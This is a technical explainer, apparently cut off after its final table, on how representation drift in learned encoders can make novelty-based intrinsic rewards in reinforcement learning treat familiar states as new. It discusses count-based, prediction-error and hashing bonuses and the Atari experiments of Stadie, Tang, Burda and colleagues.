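# How a novelty-based intrinsic reward can mistake representation drift for new states in reinforcement learning

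## Why a familiar state can look new when the features change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives an observation x, such as one frame of a video game, and picks an action a. The environment then returns the next observation x′ and a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away weighted by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Many tasks run in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a goal or loses its last life, and then start over.

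The extrinsic reward, which comes from the task itself (a game score, for example), is often sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test case, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). Rewards can also be sparse in robotics. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) trains a robot policy with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On 65 of the 90 simulated training tasks, the policy failed all ten attempts made before that training began. While every attempt scores 0, the algorithm cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones.

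An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, and designers add it to the extrinsic reward or use it in its place. A widely used kind is the novelty bonus, which is meant to be high in unfamiliar states and to fall with repeated visits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measures of novelty often rely on embeddings, the features that a neural network computes from each observation. In many systems, the network is still learning those features while the agent plays. When the features change, a state that the agent has visited thousands of times can earn a high bonus again.

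### From counting visits to predicting features

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. After n(s) visits to state s, the bonus is β/√n(s), where the constant β sets its size. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, trace this form to an algorithm for problems small enough for a table to hold every state and action. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Because n(s) never decreases, the bonus for a given state never rises.

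In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) make this property a requirement. They write that a visited state "must never register as novel again", because the agent could otherwise collect reward by cycling through a few states without exploring. Their agents explore web applications, where the requirement is easy to meet because a step earns reward only if it runs some piece of the application's code for the first time.

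In most environments, such as those observed through camera images or game frames, hardly any observation occurs twice, so a table of counts would mark nearly everything as new. Prediction error is the usual substitute. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which the agent's reward is the distance between the next observation and a model's prediction of it. The model trains on the agent's experience, so its predictions improve where the agent has been, and the reward there shrinks.

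Guessing raw pixels works badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze: no model will get the position of each leaf right, so the agent would stay curious about leaves for ever. Their answer was to predict a short summary of the observation instead. The network that turns an observation into a short vector of features is the encoder, written φ. A second network, the predictor f, guesses the features of the next observation from the current one and the action. In the form that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use, the bonus is

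r = ‖f(x,a) − φ(x′)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the guessed features and the actual ones. The vector φ(x′) is the prediction target.

Whether that target stays fixed depends on where the features come from. Random features come from an encoder whose random starting weights are never updated, so they stay the same for the whole run. Inverse-dynamics features come from an encoder that learns to predict which action led from one observation to the next, which encourages it to record what the agent can influence and leave out the leaves. Pathak and colleagues' system uses inverse-dynamics features and trains the encoder on transitions that the agent gathers with its current policy, so the encoder is a different function after a million steps than it was after a thousand.

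Representation drift is the change during training in the features that an encoder gives to the same observation. In *Discovering Intrinsic Reward with Contrastive Random Walk*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2022) identify drift as a reason why counting works less well when a network that is still learning defines the states. Drift can cause false novelty, in which the agent receives a high novelty bonus for a state it has often visited.

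Representation drift is one of several reasons why a familiar state may keep producing intrinsic reward. Two others can occur without any change in the encoder. A noisy TV is a source of randomness, such as a screen of static, that stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it, so it keeps producing a prediction-error bonus. Predictor forgetting occurs when later training on other states raises the predictor's error on old ones.

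Some bonuses also reward familiar states by design. An episodic bonus measures novelty only against the states of the current episode. The exploration method in *Never Give Up* (2020) includes one, which gives a state visited thousands of times in earlier episodes the same reward as a brand-new state if both are equally new to the current episode. Rewarding a familiar state as new is a fault only if the bonus was supposed to account for the earlier visits.

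### What one encoder update does to the bonus

Take a single transition and write the predictor's error as a vector, e = f(x,a) − φ(x′). The bonus is ‖e‖². Now the encoder trains for a while, and the features of x′ move from φ(x′) to φ(x′) + Δ. Suppose for the moment that the prediction stays where it was. The new error is e − Δ, and the new bonus is

‖e − Δ‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The first term is the old bonus. The middle term lowers the bonus if the target moves towards the prediction and raises it if the target moves away. With an error of length 0.5 and a move of length 0.1, the old bonus of 0.25 can become anything between 0.16 and 0.36. When the direction of the move is unrelated to the direction of the error, the middle term averages to zero, so drift raises the bonus by ‖Δ‖² on average.

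For a state that the predictor has learned well, e is close to zero, so the first two terms nearly vanish and the bonus is approximately ‖Δ‖², which does not include the number of visits. Earlier visits reduced e, but e measures the error against the old target. A state seen ten times and a state seen a million times therefore get about the same bonus if the predictor has learned both well and their features move equally far.

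The assumption that the prediction stays fixed holds only if the predictor takes raw observations as input. In Pathak and colleagues' system, the predictor takes encoded inputs, f(φ(x),a). *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Ermolov and Sebe, 2020) also uses encoded inputs in its world model for Atari games. In both systems, an encoder update shifts the prediction too. If the prediction moves by m, the bonus of a well-learned state becomes ‖m − Δ‖², which may be smaller or larger than ‖Δ‖².

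Suppose the encoder rotates all features by the same angle while the agent stands still in a room where nothing happens. The predictor has learned to output its input unchanged, so its prediction rotates with the target and the bonus stays at zero. Now suppose an action shifts the features by a fixed vector v, and the predictor has learned to add v. After the rotation, the true shift is a rotated copy of v, but the predictor still adds the original, and the error is the difference between them. If v has length 0.5 and rotates by 30 degrees in a plane that contains it, the bonus is about 0.07. Encoding the predictor's inputs therefore reduces the effect of drift, but less so when the features change a lot from one step to the next.

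### Two illustrations with numbers

The figures that follow are arithmetic, chosen to give a feeling for the sizes involved; they do not come from any trained system.

The first case is a sudden change with a predictor that reads raw observations. Suppose a state's feature vector has length 1 and the predictor predicts it exactly. If an encoder update rotates the vector by an angle θ, the squared distance between the old and new vectors is 2 − 2cos θ. The bonus therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.03 for a rotation of 10 degrees, and to about 0.27 for 30 degrees. For comparison, an untrained predictor with outputs of length 1 would produce a bonus of about 2, because in a space of many dimensions its output would be roughly at right angles to the target.

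If the encoder rotates the features of every state in the same way, the distances between states stay the same, so a method that uses only distances among freshly computed features is unaffected. The predictor's error still rises, because it learned the features' old positions. Training an inverse-dynamics encoder does not prevent such a rotation, since the layer that reads the features can adjust its weights to match and predict actions as well as before. However, a rotation common to all states is a single linear map, so a predictor with a linear last layer can correct for it by adjusting that layer, and practice on any few states helps with the rest. This correction doesn't work for a change that bends different parts of the feature space in different ways.

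The second illustration is slow, steady drift. Suppose the target moves a distance δ in the same direction at each step, and the predictor then closes a fraction α of the gap between its guess and the target. If the gap is g before the predictor's update, it is (1 − α)g afterward, and the target's next move adds δ. The gap stops changing when g = (1 − α)g + δ, which gives g = δ/α. With δ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.2 and the bonus at 0.04.

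A state that starts out unknown, with a gap of 1 in the direction of the drift, gets a bonus of 1 at first, about 0.23 after ten rounds and 0.042 after fifty. With a fixed target, the bonus would be below 0.00003 after fifty rounds, but here it stays above 0.04 for as long as the drift lasts. If the predictor had learned a state perfectly before the drift began, that state's bonus rises towards the same 0.04. A count bonus with β = 1, which also starts at 1, reaches 0.04 on a state's 625th visit.

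A floor like this matters because an intrinsic reward is supposed to fade. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a lasting change to the reward may pull the trained policy away from the best one. The paper gives this warning while discussing noisy transitions, but a lagging predictor produces a lasting bonus even in a world without noise.

The size of the bonus depends heavily on the assumption that the features drift in a straight line. If each move of length 0.02 instead goes in a new random direction, many of the moves cancel and the average bonus settles near 0.002, about a nineteenth of the figure for straight drift. A slow change with a trend, as when the encoder gradually adapts to a new part of the game, therefore inflates the bonus far more than jitter of the same size per step.

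The other assumption is that the predictor trains on the state after every move of the target. If it trains only after every second move, the gap settles at 0.4 and the bonus at 0.16. The bonus therefore depends on how often the agent has visited the state recently, but not on the total number of visits since training began.

### Why a changing reward is hard to learn from

A reward is non-stationary if its value for the same state or transition changes during training. Every novelty bonus is non-stationary by design, because a state should earn less reward as it becomes familiar. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues identify two sources of this change. The predictor improves, which is the point of the method, and the features change, which designers should minimize. They want a feature space to be compact, sufficient and stable, meaning that its features change little during training.

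*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy task whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. The best policy would alternate, but an agent that sees only the current observation cannot tell which kind of step it is on. A count bonus creates a similar problem because it depends on a table of counts that the agent does not observe. The paper's remedy is to include that table, or a compact stand-in for it, in the agent's input. The paper notes that methods with auxiliary networks have the same problem, because the weights of those networks change during training. With representation drift, the hidden quantity is the encoder's full set of weights, which is much harder to include in the input than a table of counts.

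Changes in the features also affect the policy. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) describes how a policy must "unlearn" its preference for areas that are no longer novel, and works around the problem by training two exploring policies in parallel and periodically resetting the one that has collected less intrinsic reward. Ordinarily the policy has to unlearn its preference for each area once, but drift can bring the bonus back, so the policy may have to learn and unlearn the same preference several times.

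A short jump in the features could also steer the agent for some time after the predictor has caught up. Many agents keep a running estimate, called Q, of the reward that will follow each action, and *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus, once received, persists in that estimate. Ermolov and Sebe's agent learns from a store of past transitions, and they recompute the bonus each time they draw one. This removes stale bonuses but not the effect of drift, because any gap between the current predictor and the current features still goes into the reward.

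### When false novelty changes what the agent does

A wrong bonus does no harm if it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Suppose drift adds the same amount c to the reward for every transition. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every action in every state by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the agent's choices stay the same. For c = 0.04 and γ = 0.99, the increase is 4.

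A novelty bonus can make an agent avoid the goal if reaching it ends the episode. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, while wandering earns a bonus of 0.04 per step indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering is worth 4 and finishing is worth 1, so the better an agent is at maximising reward, the more reliably it will avoid the goal. The problem would disappear if the bonus were multiplied by 0.01, the weight Burda and colleagues gave their curiosity reward in a few experiments on games with sparse rewards, because wandering would then be worth only 0.04.

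The same researchers report that a constant artificial reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, this reward teaches the agent to prolong the episode, which also raises its score. The researchers therefore hid the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity-driven agents and treated death as an ordinary transition.

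*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) restates a theorem, proved by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, that an added reward preserves optimal behaviour if and only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. A constant c has this form in an endless task, where Φ can equal −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If episodes can end, Φ must be zero at the end, so a constant no longer has this form.

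Some systems happen to remove drift that is equal across states. Yardımcı's bonus subtracts a running average from the prediction error and rewards only the excess, so an error increase common to all states would cancel. His encoder is also never updated, but a steady target does not guarantee useful exploration. In a first pair of training runs, the bonus brought no gain on the tasks that started at zero success. Rescaling without subtraction can amplify drift. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. As real novelty fades and the spread shrinks, dividing by a smaller number would enlarge the effect of any remaining drift.

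Uneven drift is more serious because it changes the ranking of states by reward. Suppose an agent has crossed a corridor ten thousand times and entered a side room a hundred times. The predictor's error is zero in the corridor and 0.2 in the side room, so the side room's reward, the squared error, is 0.04. An encoder update then shifts the corridor's features by 0.3 but doesn't change the side room's. The corridor's reward rises to 0.09, and the agent goes back to the corridor.

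How much a state's features drift depends on the encoder and its training. Tang and colleagues round the output of an autoencoder to a binary code and count the codes. The code of a state that the autoencoder already represents well is less prone to change, because the units that produce it have saturated and pass on almost no gradient. If that holds more widely, features drift most where the encoder fits badly. Those states will often be new, and the bonus caused by drift would then still send the agent somewhere worth exploring, even though it doesn't measure novelty. Drift is harmful when the encoder never manages to fit an old place, or when an old place's features shift as a side effect of learning about somewhere else. The second case is easy to imagine in a network where all states share the same weights. The agent finds a new room, the encoder trains on frames from it, and the bonus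 for the old rooms rises just when only the new room should earn a large one.

The problem gets worse when the agent spends time away from a state. In the lag example, the target moves by 0.02 per step whether or not the agent is there. After twenty steps away, the features have moved by 0.4. Unless training on other states happened to carry over, the agent receives a reward of 0.16 when it returns, even though the predictor had no error on that state when the agent left. An agent could keep collecting reward by rotating among a handful of places, which is the cycling that Tian and colleagues wanted to exclude.

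Drift can also hide novelty. If the encoder starts giving a new state the features of an old one, a predictor that works from encoded inputs will treat the new transition as the old one and predict it correctly, so the bonus will be close to zero. Count-based bonuses that use learned codes can fail in both directions. With β = 1, a new state that is assigned a code with ten thousand visits receives a bonus of 0.01 instead of 1, and a state with ten thousand visits whose code changes to an unused one receives 1 instead of 0.01. Missing a new state may be the worse error, because a false bonus fades as the predictor learns the changed features or the count grows, whereas an agent that receives no bonus for entering a new room may have no reason to go back.

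It is harder to say how much of this happens in real training runs, because the predictor and the encoder usually change together. Lehuger and Crosby (2021) come close to a direct comparison in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*. They trained agents on Breakout with the curiosity reward alone and varied the encoder. One encoder was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, and it kept learning during play. Another was an autoencoder of the same type, trained beforehand and then frozen. The frozen encoder gave the best game scores of the five encodings they tried, while the one that kept learning gave very unstable results.

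They also saw agents lose skills they had already acquired. This happened when the predictor's error was volatile, and only with encoders that were still training. Since every agent had a learning predictor, they judged the encoder to be the more likely cause. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate drift. The frozen autoencoder had the advantage of being trained on frames recorded by an already competent player, which the other encoders lacked. Memory limits also forced the runs with the learning autoencoder to use fewer parallel copies of the game. In addition, the experiment covered only one game.

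## Two early Atari systems that retrained their autoencoder during play

Atari agents have used encoders that keep learning during play, like the unstable one in Lehuger and Crosby's experiments, since at least 2015. Two of the early agents used an autoencoder. One gives a bonus for errors in predicting the compressed features, and the other turns the features into a binary code and counts how often each code has come up. Both groups of researchers also tested a fixed encoding, but neither set out to measure representation drift.

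### A bonus for mispredicted features

Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, added a novelty bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns from screen images how much reward each action is likely to bring. They trained an autoencoder on 250,000 game frames. Its eight hidden layers narrow to 128 units and then widen again. They used the output of the sixth layer, just past the narrowest point, as the feature vector φ(x). They chose that layer by experiment. On the submarine game Seaquest, it led to higher average scores over 20 runs than the narrowest layer did.

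A much smaller two-layer network, the dynamics model, serves as the predictor. From the features of the current frame and the chosen action, it guesses the features of the next frame. If e is the squared error of that guess, e_max the largest error so far and t the number of steps since training began, the bonus is

β · (e / e_max) / (t · C),

where β and C are constants.

Dividing by t makes the bonus fade on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the predictor has learned. The autoencoder is first trained on frames from play after 250,000 steps, and a run lasts 5 million, so the same relative error produces a bonus twenty times smaller at the end of the run than at that first training. Even if steady drift keeps the relative error from falling, the bonus still shrinks towards zero. However, a new room found late in training also receives a very small bonus.

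Dividing by e_max is riskier when the encoder changes. The maximum never goes down, so after a retraining it still reflects errors measured in the old features. A short burst of false novelty, in which the predictor makes large errors, could also raise the maximum and reduce the reward for real novelty for the rest of the run. For example, if the maximum rises from 1 to 4, a new state with an error of 1 gets a quarter of the reward it would otherwise have gotten.

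The order of the updates also matters. The dynamics model trains once per epoch (50,000 steps), and in the published algorithm any encoder update comes immediately afterward. The dynamics model then spends a whole epoch using features it has never trained on. Its inputs and targets come from the same encoder, so part of the change may cancel out, but any remaining error affects that epoch's rewards. The agent stores those rewards with the bonus already added and learns from them later.

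Stadie and colleagues give two different retraining schedules. In describing the algorithm, they write that retraining every fifth epoch was enough, but in the note to their results they write that they retrained every epoch. The mismatch would affect one epoch in five on the first schedule and nearly every epoch on the second. Each retraining uses the latest 250,000 frames, or five epochs of play, so a room that the agent has not entered for five epochs drops out of the training set, and nothing then keeps its features from changing in later retraining.

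### Trained beforehand or retrained during play

The researchers compared two versions of the system on 14 Atari games, with 100 epochs per run. In Static AE, they trained the autoencoder once, before the agent began to learn. In Dynamic AE, they first trained it after five epochs, on frames from the agent's own play, and then retrained it periodically.

Overall, the two methods nearly tied. Static AE scored higher on 6 games and Dynamic AE on 7, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The paper also reports the area under each learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns quickly. The count is again 6 to 7 by this measure, but the method that does better is different for Breakout and Q\*bert.

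The two versions scored very differently on some games. On Frostbite, Static AE reached 649 and Dynamic AE 380. The same DQN without any bonus scored 369, so the bonus gave almost no benefit when the encoder was retrained. On Asteroids, Static AE scored 1486, Dynamic AE 939, and the DQN without a bonus 1043. Dynamic AE did better on Seaquest, with 4472 against 2636 for Static AE and 2106 without a bonus.

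The experiment can't show that drift caused the harm in Frostbite or that up-to-date features caused the gain in Seaquest, because the two autoencoders trained on different images. Static AE learned from the play of a random agent or, according to another passage, of a DQN in training. Dynamic AE learned from whatever the current agent was seeing. A random agent seldom gets far into a game, so retraining should help most where later screens look different. Frostbite adds platforms as the player advances, but Dynamic AE did worse than Static AE there.

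The scores are also averages over only three trials, and the researchers did not measure how far the features moved. They could have checked for drift directly, with fairly little computation, by keeping a few hundred old frames and computing the bonus for each just before and just after every retraining.

They did plot the dynamics models' average error relative to the maximum, e_max, and this ratio fell to about half its peak by the end of training. This is weak evidence against serious drift. The curve pools all games and trials, so it doesn't separate the fixed encoder from the retrained one. A rise in e_max would also lower the curve even if the raw errors didn't change. The researchers acknowledge that the bonus makes the reward non-stationary, but say this was not a major problem in practice. That may be right for the bonus as a whole, since their method had the best learning-curve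 score on 7 of the 14 games.

*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) varied the training schedule more directly. It presents STAX, a method that searches for policies with new kinds of behaviour, using an autoencoder to describe what each policy does. One variant used an untrained autoencoder, another kept training the same one, and a third retrained it from scratch each time. The untrained variant explored much worse. The other two differed only slightly in how much they explored, although retraining from scratch presumably changes the features far more than continued training does. Even so, this slight difference often kept the variant retrained from scratch from finding a hard-to-reach reward. STAX looks for a varied collection of policies rather than training one agent on a prediction-error bonus, so the result applies only loosely to Stadie and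 colleagues' system.

### Q\*bert and the change of background colour

Exploration bonuses lowered the score on Q\*bert from 4649 to 3291 with Static AE and 3263 with Dynamic AE. The game's background changes colour after the first level. According to Stadie and colleagues, the dynamics model could not adapt quickly to the change, and almost every state then received nearly the same bonus. They had seen similarly uniform bonuses when they trained a dynamics model to predict raw pixels.

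Representation drift can also give familiar-looking positions a high bonus, but here the cause was a change in the observations rather than in the encoder. Frames from the second level are new images, and even a frozen encoder may give them unfamiliar features. The scores fit this explanation, since Static AE lost about as much as Dynamic AE even though its encoder could not drift.

One can tell the two causes apart by running a stored frame from the first level through the encoder again. If its features are unchanged, the encoder has not drifted. A shift in the input can still lead to drift later, because the natural way to make an encoder cope with a new colour is to retrain it on the new frames, which may change the features it produces for the first level.

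The colour change may not account for the whole loss. For comparison, the researchers also ran Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on randomly varied estimates of each action's value. It uses no dynamics model or bonus, yet it scored 3251 on Q\*bert, slightly below both versions of the bonus. With three trials per method, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the flat bonuses.

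### Counting by a learned code

A small change in the features usually changes a prediction error only slightly. When visits are counted by code, the same change either leaves a state's code and count as they were or gives the state a different code, with its own count. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that in ordinary count-based methods, the visit counts are the only part of the reward that changes. When the code is still being learned, the assignment of states to counts changes too.

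In #Exploration, first released in 2016 and published in final form in 2017, Tang and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn game frames into binary codes. In each iteration, their agent plays 100,000 steps with its current policy. The autoencoder takes the latest frame, shrunk to 52 by 52 pixels, and passes it through a layer whose units each output a number between 0 and 1. This layer has 256 units in the final version and 512 in an earlier one. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 gives the code.

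The program then shortens the code to 64 bits with SimHash, which multiplies the code by a fixed matrix of random numbers and keeps only the sign of each result. In a table, the program adds one to the count n for every code that occurred in the batch. It then adds a bonus of β/√n to the game's reward at each step and trains the policy on the total. The autoencoder trains on recent frames after every third iteration, so a run of 500 iterations includes about 166 updates.

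Rounding would be unreliable if many units gave outputs near one half, where a tiny change in the weights can turn a 0 into a 1. One way Tang and colleagues counter this is to add random noise of up to 0.3 in either direction to each unit's output during training. The autoencoder can then rebuild the image only if it keeps the outputs for different images well apart, which pushes them towards 0 and 1.

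The noise has no such effect on a unit that the autoencoder doesn't use, because disturbing that unit does not harm the rebuilt image. For these units the researchers add a term to the training loss,

(λ/K) · Σ min{(1 − b)², b²},

where b is a unit's output, K is the number of units and λ is set to 10. The penalty for a unit is zero at 0 or 1 and largest at one half. Without it, they write, the code is more likely to oscillate, and the resulting bit flips destabilise the counts.

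### Keeping the codes consistent

The researchers warn that a state's code has to stay fairly consistent over time, which is hard to ensure while the autoencoder keeps training on the latest data. They call a much shorter code and slower training obvious remedies. With slower training, the features change more slowly, but the encoder also takes longer to learn good features for a newly discovered room.

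A shorter code has fewer bits that can flip, but different states may share the same code. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of code length using codes computed from raw pixels. On Venture, a game of monsters and treasure rooms, the agent scored 0 with 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 codes, and 263 with 256 bits. They therefore also rely on the penalty term and on saturation, the tendency of units with outputs near 0 or 1 to stop changing.

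The projection to 64 bits gives limited protection, because an update that flips one of the 256 bits in the long code would usually give the state a new entry in the table. If the program writes the bits as −1 and 1, that flip turns the code vector by about 7 degrees. Each of the 64 signs then changes with probability 7/180, or about 0.04, and the probability that all 64 stay the same is only about 0.07.

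A stronger reduction makes a single flipped bit less likely to change the code. *Learning-Driven Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reimplemented the method with a projection from 512 bits to 24. By the same arithmetic, a single flip would leave the 24-bit code unchanged about half the time.

As an invented example, suppose each of the 64 final bits flips with probability 0.01 at every update of the autoencoder, independently of the others. A state's code then stays the same through an update with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. If it changes, a state with 10,000 visits gets an unused code, and its bonus on the next visit jumps from β/100 to β. At this rate, a state's count would restart after about two updates on average, or roughly every 600,000 steps of a 50-million-step run. As with the lagging predictor, the bonus would then mostly reflect recent visits.

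Two details of the real system make the problem less severe than this suggests. First, the program adds a whole batch to the count table before it computes any bonus. If the agent passes through the state 100 times in the next batch, all 100 visits earn β/10, which is ten times too much instead of a hundred times. The bonus jumps all the way to β only if the agent visits the state once in that batch, so the largest false bonuses go to places that the agent once visited often and now rarely enters. Second, bit flips are unlikely to be independent. If an update moves the features of one room, many bits may flip together in that room's frames, while frames from other rooms keep their codes. More codes would then stay unchanged for the same average flip rate.

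Yin, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that codes can be unreliable even without drift. They trained their autoencoder before the agent began to explore, then used it to look up counts for frames that a second network predicted. Although the predicted frames were almost identical to the real ones, the codes for the two differed by more than one bit on average in all five games tested, which made the counts meaningless.

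Yin and colleagues addressed this with a second round of training that penalised the distance between a real frame's features and those of its prediction. The mismatch shrank considerably, but the rebuilt images became slightly blurred. A similar penalty on the distance between a stored frame's old and new features might keep codes stable when the autoencoder is updated. It would also make the encoder less free to adapt, and Yin and colleagues found it very difficult to match codes while rebuilding the images well.

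### Learned codes against fixed ones

Tang and colleagues compared their learned codes with two kinds that never change. For the raw-pixel codes, they applied SimHash directly to the image. For the BASS codes, they divided the screen into square cells, averaged each colour within a cell and sorted the averages into 20 levels. The hand-designed BASS features roughly record where objects are. The scores below are averages after 50 million steps.

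| Game | No bonus | Raw-pixel codes | BASS codes | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Frostbite | 2869 | 4683 | 3150 | 5214 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 |
| Solaris | 2758 | 2897 | 1201 | 4467 |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 |

The learned codes beat the raw-pixel codes on all six games, so any instability in them did less harm than the learned features did good. The margin is small on Gravitar, where the agent with no bonus did slightly better than both. The comparison is flawed because the learned codes had 64 bits and three training runs, while the raw-pixel codes had 256 bits and five runs. The difference in length probably does not explain the result, because cutting the raw-pixel codes to 64 bits lowered their score to 4029 on Frostbite and 218 on Venture, which would have widened the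 gap.

The learned codes beat BASS in three games and lost to it in three, including Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where the agent has to find its way through a series of rooms. Drift could have contributed to the losses, but the researchers give a simpler explanation, which is that BASS captures object positions better. They also printed the learned codes for 50 consecutive frames in each of three games, which shows how the code changes as the game proceeds. A test for drift would instead need the codes for a single frame after successive updates.

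Other experiments in the paper, using codes that do not drift, suggest how much false novelty can lower an agent's score. On Frostbite, 512-bit raw-pixel codes made nearly every state look new because of trivial image details. The agent scored 1117, compared with 2869 for the agent with no bonus, even with β halved to keep the average bonus at a similar level. On Venture, 512-bit codes gave the best result of the five lengths tested, so the damage depends on the game.

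The researchers also hand-built a code for Montezuma's Revenge from the game's memory, including the room number and the player's position. The agent using this code scored 5661, but its score fell to 3112 when they added an entry filled with random values. The random entry spreads the visits to each state over many codes, much as repeated bit flips would. However, random values inflate the bonus for all well-visited states by about the same factor in the long run, whereas an encoder update can affect some rooms but not others.

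Researchers still use learned codes for counting. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for agents that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. The method lowers the estimated value of rare state-action pairs instead of rewarding them. If a code changed after counting began, a common pair would look rare and the method would wrongly penalize it.

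### The same games in 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, report average scores of 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,436 on Venture, compared with 75 and 445 for the learned codes. Their method saves positions in the game, returns to the most promising ones and takes random actions from there. A novelty score helps to choose the positions, but the method doesn't train a policy on it. They argue that a policy trained on an intrinsic reward needs a great deal of experience because it must keep adapting as the reward changes. Unlike the 2015 and 2016 agents, their method needs a simulator that can return to any saved position.

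*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that also computes its intrinsic reward from a changing representation. Wayfarer learns features that vary slowly along its path through the game, and a set of skills that it can select as if each were a single action. A skill's intrinsic reward is the increase in one feature between two moments, and its twin's reward is the decrease. Whenever Wayfarer replays a transition, it computes the feature's value at both moments with the current encoder. Ermolov and Sebe's agent also recomputes its bonus, but unlike Wayfarer, it has a predictor that can lag behind the features. Wayfarer's training objective also rules out arbitrary rotations of the features, one form of drift.

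On ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer did better overall than two established agents that also learn from a single stream of play. It scored highest of the agents compared on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Wayfarer's intrinsic rewards do not measure novelty, so the result does not show that a novelty bonus would be safe with the same encoder. Drift also changes the skills built on the encoder's features, so a skill that once led to a reward may later lead somewhere else. Lintunen and Machado call this one of the biggest challenges in learning each skill's value.

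## Four feature spaces compared on 54 environments

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, so its features cover everything on the screen, including scenery that doesn't affect the agent. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an encoder on inverse dynamics, a task meant to leave such scenery out. In 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues compared these inverse-dynamics features with raw pixels, random features and autoencoder features. Random features did surprisingly well, which the researchers attributed to their staying fixed and so being easier to predict.

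### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues distinguish three sources of change in what an agent observes: things it controls; things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver; and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They wanted features that capture the first two and ignore the third.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module has two models that share an encoder φ. The inverse model predicts the agent's action from φ(x) and φ(x′). The forward model is the predictor, and its squared error is the intrinsic reward. The two models train together, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse loss and 0.2 on the forward loss. The inverse loss also discourages the encoder from giving every frame the same features, which would bring the forward error to zero but leave the inverse model with no information about the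 action.

Moving leaves don't help the inverse model tell a left turn from a right turn, so training doesn't push the encoder to record them. A test of this in VizDoom, a 3D environment based on the game Doom, filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still got a perfect score on a task whose goal was 270 steps away. An agent that predicted raw pixels managed the same task without the noise but struggled when the noise was added.

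The car is a bigger problem. Like the leaves, its movements don't help the inverse model infer the agent's last action, so training doesn't push the encoder to record the car either. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that inverse-dynamics features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

The features can even fail to distinguish places that the agent walks between. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, s₁ to s₆, where one action moves a step forward and the other a step back. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same features, so that s₁ looks like s₄, s₂ like s₅ and s₃ like s₆. The inverse model still predicts every action correctly, because each ordered pair of feature vectors occurs with only one action. Once a curious agent's forward model has learned the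 moves among s₁, s₂ and s₃, the step from s₃ to s₄ would earn a reward, but the steps from s₄ to s₅ and from s₅ to s₆ would earn little, because they look the same as the steps from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃.

An inverse model that compares states several steps apart can avoid such mergers. Theorists have proved this under certain assumptions, including a finite number of states. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) still uses the one-step version, with continuous states, and explicitly disclaims those guarantees.

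### Three criteria and no perfect encoder

Burda and colleagues wanted features to be stable, because features that shift during training add avoidable change to the reward. They also wanted features to be compact (few in number and free of irrelevant detail) and sufficient (containing everything important). With insufficient features, the agent may get no reward for exploring some relevant part of the environment. The researchers rated the four candidates as follows.

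| Feature space | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational-autoencoder features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe |

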